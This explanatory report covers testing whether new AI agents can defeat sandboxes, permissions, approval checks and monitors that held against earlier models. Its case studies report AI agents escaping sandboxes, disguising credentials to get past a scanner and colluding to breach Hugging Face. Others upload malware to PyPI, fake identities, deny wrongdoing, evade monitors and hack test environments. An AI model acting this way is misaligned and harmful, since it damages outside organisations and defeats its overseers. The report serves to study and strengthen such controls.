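# Testing before release whether a new AI model can defeat controls that held against earlier models

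## What the test asks and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. The companies that build and use agents restrict them with controls, which limit what an agent can do or what it can do unseen. A control that held against one model may fail against a stronger or more persistent one, so developers, outside evaluators and some users test their controls again before putting a new model into service. Each test covers one model and one set of controls, and a change in either makes the old result doubtful.

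Suppose a software company has run a coding agent for a year inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. The agent can edit a copy of the company's code and has no internet connection. About two hundred times that year, a task needed something from outside the sandbox, and each time the agent stopped and reported the obstacle. The developer now offers a stronger model, and the company has to decide whether the old sandbox is still sufficient. The logs are mostly evidence of how the old model behaved rather than how well the sandbox works, because an agent that gives up at the first refusal barely tests the sandbox.

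*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI met this problem with a new model built for very long tasks. OpenAI's earlier models stopped at the limits of a sandbox and returned to the user, whereas the new model often kept trying, and in one case found a weakness after an hour.

### The agent and its parts

A model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The company in the example therefore gets a new agent when it swaps the model and keeps everything else, and results a developer obtained in its own harness may not hold in the company's. Some writers distinguish the harness from the scaffold.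 Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the scaffold as what the model works from (its instructions, tools and format) and the harness as what makes the agent run. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, and the distinction matters little for control tests because a change in either can alter what an agent attempts.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning and actions in that run, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the airline's database holds no reservation. A control test needs both the trajectory and the outcome, because an agent may deliver good code after using systems it should not have used, and only the trajectory would show that.

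### The kinds of control

A sandbox contains an agent by leaving it no open way out, whatever it tries. Its owner assumes that the isolation has no flaw the model can find in the time available, and that someone has actually closed the openings. The second assumption is easy to overlook. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 cyber test in which no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated it from the institute's own systems. However, the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and a few agents used it to act against outside people and organisations.

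Permissions are rules about which files, accounts, commands and network addresses an agent may use. They block everything else, as long as the agent uses only the access its owner gave it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanied the model in April 2026, describes rare exceptions. When the model lacked credentials for a task, it sometimes looked for them in the resources it could reach. It also sometimes started helper agents with wider permissions than the user probably intended. Anthropic's monitoring found each kind of behaviour in under 0.01% of the model's outputs, mostly from earlier versions of the model. At that rate, a company whose agents produce a million outputs a month could still see dozens of cases.

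An approval check makes the agent wait before a sensitive step until a person or a second program agrees to it. The check works only if the approver reads the request and can tell the step's purpose from the step itself. The second condition becomes doubtful over hours or days of autonomous work because, as OpenAI observed, every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved.

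A monitor is a person or program that watches a run and can raise an alert or stop it. It blocks nothing until it detects something, so it is useful only if misconduct leaves traces and the alert comes before the damage. Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, so they also depend on the model being candid there. That candor is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

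Misuse classifiers are filters that block prohibited requests or outputs. Developers aim them mainly at people who want the model's help with something harmful, and the filters work only if the harmful purpose shows in the text they scan. Evaluators often switch them off. OpenAI (2026) explained why in a statement on outside cyber evaluations, saying that lowered safeguards let a tester measure what the model can do, which differs from how it ordinarily behaves in public use.

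Training that makes a model less inclined to overstep reduces how often the controls have to work, but it is not a control in this sense because it provides no barrier when the model tries to overstep anyway.

### Four questions

Reports on new models tend to conflate four questions: whether the model can do harm when it tries, whether it tends to do harm, whether a given control stops it, and whether the whole system of controls stops it.

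The first concerns capability. Zero Energy is AISI's simulated company network, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and told them to attack. The result shows a large gain in capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successors, but it doesn't measure how often any of them would attack a network unasked.

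Such a rate would measure propensity, which is how often a model does something unprompted. Two figures for GPT-6 Astra show how much propensity depends on the situation. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks later, the same model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects in more than a quarter of AISI's simulations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The figures are compatible because ordinary coding tasks presumably offer few occasions for such an attack, so a model can behave well across thousands of them and still behave badly in a setting that offers one.

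To learn whether a control stops a model, the tester needs runs in which the model tries to get around it. OpenAI obtained some of these runs by replay, which means re-running a model from recorded situations. It put its long-task model back in a small set of internal environments where the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier behavior.

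Answering the third question for each control separately does not answer the fourth, because the controls may fail on the same attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox lets through one serious attempt in a hundred and a monitor misses one in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in a thousand gets past both. But a model that finds a quiet way out of the sandbox may well have found one that the monitor cannot detect either. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape and the combined rate is one in a hundred, the same as for the sandbox alone. Only a test of the controls together can show which rate is closer to the real one.

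A test of whether a new model can defeat existing controls answers the third and fourth questions. It also draws on the first two, because capability affects how strongly the model can attack the controls and propensity affects how often it will do so. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) group the same material under means, motive and opportunity, and place tests of controls under opportunity. In their view, harm requires all three, so a developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that any one of them is absent.

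Evidence for one of these can be mistaken for evidence for another. The company with two hundred uneventful stops has learned something about motive but thinks it has learned about opportunity. Testers avoid this mistake by instructing the model to attack the control. This shows them how good the control is, but they can no longer directly observe how often the model would have tried on its own.

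### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most of the published evidence comes from security exercises. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading checks whether the agent produces the text, not how it got it. AISI's tasks have rules and an intended route. When the institute checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, all five took shortcuts or broke the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

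A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent has to link many steps into one attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, uses two ranges: a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes 7. Zero Energy, a newer range, is harder than both. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains. The agent starts on a machine with network access but no credentials for those domains, and must gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

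Even this network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. AISI acknowledged in mid-2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy does have automated protection on its machines. But Zorz notes that no person or AI system responds to an intrusion, that there are no real users, and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

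For the company with the coding agent, a further difference probably matters more. In a range, the model is told to get past the barrier, whereas in ordinary work it is told to repair some code and the barrier happens to be in the way. Success in a range is a reason to doubt that a comparable control would hold if the model tried to defeat it, but doesn't show whether the model ever would try. A monitor may also perform quite differently against an agent ordered to attack than against one that strays outside its limits on the third day of a routine job. Failure in a range is only modest reassurance, because ordinary work can give the model things the exercise withholds, such as valid credentials and the trust of colleagues.

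The skills that these exercises measure also don't all improve together. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's average success rate on single network-attack challenges was 100%, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the rates were 100% and 85%. On evasion, presumably the skill most relevant to a monitor, they were 52% and 51%. A rise in overall cyber capability therefore doesn't show which of a company's controls has become weaker.

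### Who tests, and when

The developer has the model first, can test it with any safeguard on or off, and has records of its own employees' use. It may hire an evaluator such as Irregular for a specialised assessment. Government institutes also test models, and AISI, as a trusted partner, may disable filters that the public cannot. The remaining party is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems. The deployer usually gets the model last, but only it knows its harness, permissions and data, and the other parties' results don't cover a sandbox they have never examined.

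Tests can take place before internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model), before limited release to chosen outside organisations, before general release, and at each later upgrade. These stages can follow one another quickly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, set out a rollout to a limited set of organisations at once and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, which leaves little time to learn from the limited stage. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of partners, with no plan for general sale, and urged even them not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. At an upgrade, testing falls to the deployer. Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can adopt a stronger model in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. Which findings should stop a release at any of these stages is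 a separate question about thresholds.

### Why internal deployment counts

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The danger that controls on agents are meant to limit often begins at this stage, before release to customers. Kwon and Casper point out that a model inside the developer may run with fewer safeguards and with access that no customer would get, such as the ability to change experimental code or launch the training of other models. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses such access to tamper with its developer's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

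Developers also use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before public release, according to Delaney and colleagues (about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview). A test just before release covers none of that period. The evaluation group METR raised this objection to then-standard practice early, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

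A cautious start with internal use makes some sense because employees are known to the company, the company controls the environment, and some failures appear only in real work. OpenAI discovered its long-task model's behaviour through limited, monitored internal use after its existing tests had missed it. But this is hardly a reason to skip the test beforehand, and developers seem to have accepted that in 2026. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model, and kept it out of the company's agent tools while staff ran about a dozen checks in parallel. The window did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged in later internal use, but Anthropic said it would repeat the exercise with more tests inside real agent harnesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, recommended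 that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. By September OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that a model of Astra's class must pass first.

The law is less settled on internal use. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer could truthfully report that it tested a model before deployment even if its own staff had already used it for months. The act also requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use and how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that it never defines "extensively". According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

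## Why a control that stopped one model may not stop the next

In the best-documented case, which OpenAI described in July 2026, a sandbox that had held against earlier models failed against OpenAI's newer model for very long tasks.

### OpenAI's long-running model

About two months earlier, the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model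 searched for a weakness, found one after about an hour and published the result. Earlier models had found no weakness and given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak did little harm, but closing the gap afterwards could not make the result private again.

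A sandbox is meant to contain a model even when the model disregards or misreads its owner's instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* quotes the writer Ed Zitron, who mocked "escaping sandbox" as a dramatic way to say that the model had ignored its instructions. The model did ignore one of two conflicting instructions, and the sandbox failed to contain it.

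In a second incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to retrieve their solutions from the system that graded the work. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

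OpenAI then paused internal access and rebuilt its safeguards. It wrote new tests based on the failures, and reported that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It had found that its models retained instructions less well as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has examined it. Finally, it made it easier for users to see what the model was doing in long sessions.

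To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported an improvement but gave no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the monitor now catches 60% of the misaligned actions or 95%. OpenAI gave three examples of misses it judged to be low severity. In one, the model started a second coding session with the usual approval checks off, although it didn't need that setting. In another, a resource had disappeared, and the model searched other machines under its owner's account and tried, but failed, to enter machines that belonged to other employees. In the third, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but that command timed out before it took effect.

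These ratings seem to reflect the damage done more than the behaviour. A timeout was the only reason the order to end every process had no serious consequences, as the Substack writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out. A rating based on outcomes can therefore change with the next model even if the behaviour stays the same.

OpenAI restored limited access after these tests. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version conservative and was still adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment makes the control slightly different from the one tested in the replay, so the replay needs repeating from time to time.

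Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candour, but objected that the new safeguards mostly catch attempts and do little to remove the motive for them. He argued that if a model finds several surprising ways out of a sandbox, its developer should expect smarter models to find more, even after closing the known ones. His objection somewhat understates the training on instructions, which does act on the model's behaviour. But OpenAI did not publish how often the model tried to get past its limits before and after that training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the motive remains.

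### Skill

A more skilled model can find a weakness that its predecessor would have missed, and the difference in skill between successive models can be large. On FrontierCyber, a set of security challenges built on real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, according to Irregular.

A model's skill can also change while its name stays the same. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, versions saved at different points in its development. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier checkpoint completed the institute's 32-step corporate range in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the newer checkpoint also completed the industrial range, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. A company that tests its controls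 against one checkpoint should therefore find out whether the next model delivered under the same name is the same checkpoint.

### The arithmetic of persistence

A model can also defeat a control simply by trying more often. Suppose that each attempt finds a gap with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

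1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of defeating the control, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after a hundred, 63% after a thousand and 95% after three thousand.

In the earlier example, a company's coding agent stopped at its sandbox two hundred times in a year. Even if we generously count every stop as a real attempt, a sandbox with p at 0.1% would have about an 82% chance of getting through the year without an escape. An uneventful year is therefore roughly what the company should have expected, even with this flaw. If the new model makes fifty attempts on each occasion, it makes ten thousand a year, and the chance of at least one escape exceeds 99.99%, although the sandbox is the same and the new model is no more skilled than the old one.

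As long as the overall chance of escape is small, making ten times as many attempts raises it about as much as a tenfold increase in p would. This makes it hard to tell from an escape whether the new model was cleverer or just more persistent. OpenAI's account of the speedrun doesn't show which, because it describes the earlier models as both less persistent and unable to find a weakness. A tester could separate the two explanations by telling the old model to keep trying. If it then escapes too, the sandbox was always weak and had held only because the old model stopped trying.

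The formula also shows why a monitor that can stop a run is valuable even if it misses a lot. Suppose it detects only one failed attempt in ten, and an alert ends the run for good. On each attempt, the agent has a 0.1% chance of escaping and about a 10% chance of triggering an alert. Its chance of escaping before an alert is about 1%, however many attempts it is willing to make. This protection shrinks if people restart the run after each alert. OpenAI's monitor lets the user resume a paused session, which is sensible for false alarms, but a user who resumes by habit lets the agent keep trying.

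All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice, and the error can go in either direction. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time on average across a large number of sandboxes. If every sandbox has a small flaw that any attempt might hit, a thousand attempts on one of them have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as above. The average is also 0.1% if one sandbox in a thousand has an opening that the model finds at once and the others have none it can find, but then a thousand attempts on a randomly chosen sandbox are no more likely to succeed than one. An agent that keeps trying small variations on a failed idea is closer to this second case, so the formula overstates the risk.

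The formula understates the risk when the agent learns from its failures. In the scanner incident, the model learned from the first refusal what the scanner reacted to and adjusted its next attempt. OpenAI concluded that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. For such an agent, p rises with each attempt, so an estimate based on the first few attempts will be too low.

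The speedrun case does not provide a value for p either, because OpenAI reported how long the model searched but not how many attempts it made. The formula is more useful as a warning about small probabilities than for forecasting when a particular sandbox will fail.

### Longer runs and harmless-looking steps

Run length matters separately from persistence. Even an agent that gives up on each obstacle after one try will meet far more obstacles in a week of work than in ten minutes. It may also follow its instructions less reliably, since OpenAI found that its models remembered them less well in long runs. This matters most for limits that exist only as instructions, such as the order to post results only to Slack. An hour-long test can miss such a failure if it first occurs on the third day. OpenAI also warned that tests designed for shorter tasks may not expose what a persistent model does.

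Longer runs also weaken controls that judge one action at a time, such as permissions and approval checks, because actions that are acceptable separately can have an unacceptable combined result. For example, a company might let an agent read customers' names for one purpose and their account balances for another, and let it write to a folder that outside contractors can open. The company would refuse a request to give contractors a list of names and balances, but the agent could put that list in the folder without any single step breaking a rule.

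The number of possible combinations of actions grows much faster than the number of actions. A run of 20 actions contains 190 pairs, and a run of 2,000 contains almost two million. Nobody can write a rule for each pair, let alone for longer sequences. This is presumably why OpenAI turned to a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and assesses what the actions are working towards. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, such a monitor relies on judgement, so it can raise false alarms or miss a bad sequence that has a plausible explanation. A deployer that replaces a list with a monitor still needs to test the monitor.

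### Agents that share what they find

Companies often run many agents at once and treat each as a separate case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which that assumption failed. The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board.

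Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone. This was partly because some agents took part in experiments that risked their own tasks to produce information for the others. In the simple model of persistence, every agent starts from nothing and can draw only on its own attempts. Suppose that each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, but most likely only one or two will. If the agents can communicate, one that finds the gap can tell all the others. They can also divide the search and avoid repeating each other's failures, which makes a discovery more likely.

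A test that runs one agent at a time would show none of this. It would probably also miss that the barrier between the agents is itself a control, which a new model may be able to cross even if the old one never tried to.

### Three successive models on one network

Published results for successive models are often hard to compare because the tasks or conditions changed between tests. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is useful because it reports tests of three OpenAI models on the same network, Zero Energy.

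AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders analysed likely threats in advance and followed many standard defensive practices. AISI expected the network to remain difficult for some time, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

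| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines reported these figures, but the medians are a better guide to the usual time and cost of a run.

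GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. An organisation that tested a network like this one against Sol would have recorded no break-ins, then faced a model two months later that broke in every time. A count of complete break-ins gives no warning of such a jump, because a model stopped at the last step scores the same as one stopped at the first. Sol's score of zero may also understate its ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting.

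The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This is a problem for defenders whose controls are designed around known methods of attack, because success against those methods is little evidence that a control will stop an attacker that develops its own.

The set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The network may therefore be harder to enter than the result suggests. The error affects the comparison between models less, since Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed. Thesis9 reports that the next version of AISI's range will have separate starting points outside and inside the network.

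Other conditions limit what a company can infer from the result about its own network. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off and without internet access. Zero Energy has no cloud systems and is smaller than most corporate networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. No defenders were on watch, so the study doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. AISI still describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving the range doesn't show the limit of what these models can do.

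AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

### Whether better behaviour lets a control do less

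Controls matter less if models rarely try to get around them, and some evidence suggests that newer models try less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it was significantly less likely to take excessive access or circumvent controls in realistic browsing and workplace tests. OpenAI regards training models to behave this way as its main protection against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable, which also supports giving the model's behaviour a large role.

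A company that uses agents for routine work may well have fewer incidents with a better-behaved model. But whether it can safely relax a control depends on both how often an agent tries to get past the control and how often those tries succeed. In an invented example, an old model meets 10,000 obstacles in a year, tries to get around 2% of them and succeeds in 5% of its tries, which makes ten breaches. A new model facing the same number of obstacles tries half as often, at 1%, which would offset a doubling of the success rate. But its success rate is four times as high, at 20%, so the company has twenty breaches.

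In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Astra also solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges, and its success rate on Zero Energy was 100%, compared with 0% for Sol. None of these figures measures success against an ordinary company sandbox, and a flag for bad behaviour does not necessarily mean that the model tried to defeat a control. Even so, the figures do not support the assumption that behaviour has improved faster than capability.

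Astra's behaviour is also harder to be sure of, because its written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did. OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. They don't show that Astra conceals anything in ordinary work. But if the monitor has become less able to detect bad behaviour, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model had announced its own evasion of the scanner, and a control that relies on such announcements will work less well against a model that makes fewer of them.

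Newer models have not always behaved better. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to beat a chess program that they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36%. The long-running model of 2026 was also worse than its predecessors at stopping when a sandbox blocked it. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz). OpenAI had by then paused Astra's training for two weeks.

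Astra's attacks on simulated open-source projects show that a model that rarely tries to overstep on average may do so more often in some settings. A company cannot know in advance which of its tasks will resemble those simulations, so before relaxing any controls it would need to measure how often the new model tries to overstep on the company's own tasks.

Although Astra was the better-behaved model, OpenAI tightened its controls. It isolated Astra more strictly and monitored full trajectories throughout internal use. It also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools, which it said took significant computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by late October the internal monitoring system had four automated layers ahead of the human responders, and that OpenAI was testing it on recorded incidents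 and simulated attacks.

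## Tests in 2026 that reached outside organisations

In the summer of 2026, several tests of what new AI models could do in a cyberattack turned into attacks on real organisations. OpenAI disclosed the largest on 21 July, and others became public over the next three weeks. In most cases, the control that should have stopped the agents was missing, so they did not have to defeat one. The main exception was the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

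### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and did not plan to release it.

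Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. It could install software only from a package server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI had switched off its misuse classifiers. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server that let them reach the internet.

The same server had failed before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes on it by mid-May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of it. A security alert on 27 June led staff to that run, but they advised that it did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations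 on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again by a different route. The research model was trained while the earlier openings existed, so it may already have learned that the server was worth probing.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents started with login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then exploited weaknesses in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from access to a single server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also copied some private data into public datasets on the platform.

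The agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account on another company's service, which OpenAI does not name. They took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service, although Modal said its own platform was not compromised. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents that joined the attack, out of roughly 1,200 on the shared message board. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's grader worked. Most already had the correct flag through a shortcut, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so they could have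 submitted the flag days earlier and passed.

### Four incidents in Irregular's environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and Anthropic added a fourth in a later assessment. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models, and all took place during capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular had built.

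A misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet, although their prompts said they had no access. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, but they had their usual safety training.

Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real website. The agent had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later reported that the agent also deleted records.

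In a single run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and at one point it tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register the address. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

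An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others but does not think it was more severe.

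### The UK institute's cyber ranges

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access on purpose so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
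|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting others to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. In Sol's one bad run, according to OpenAI, the model used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. The rate of nine runs in 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such activity on its own.

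In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise, according to a diagram reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), who quotes from AISI's technical paper. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial. A human maintainer refused the code, but a suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access.

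AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Related cases at OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot

OpenAI also had an incident in Irregular's environments that closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the internet connection was open by mistake. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

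Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had a similar incident. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 breached an unidentified company and altered its internal systems, according to The News's summary of a report by The Information. Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta has not named the company or said whether any data was exposed.

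Models from three developers therefore attacked real systems from one evaluator's environments, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of separate failures. A developer can also be affected by a fault in an evaluator's environments that the developer cannot detect by checking its own infrastructure.

A milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. It reached GitHub during a test in which the American company Frontier Security was assessing it for defensive work. Frontier warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*). Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, describes a dispute over whether to blame the model's behaviour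 or the sandbox's configuration. An entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm.

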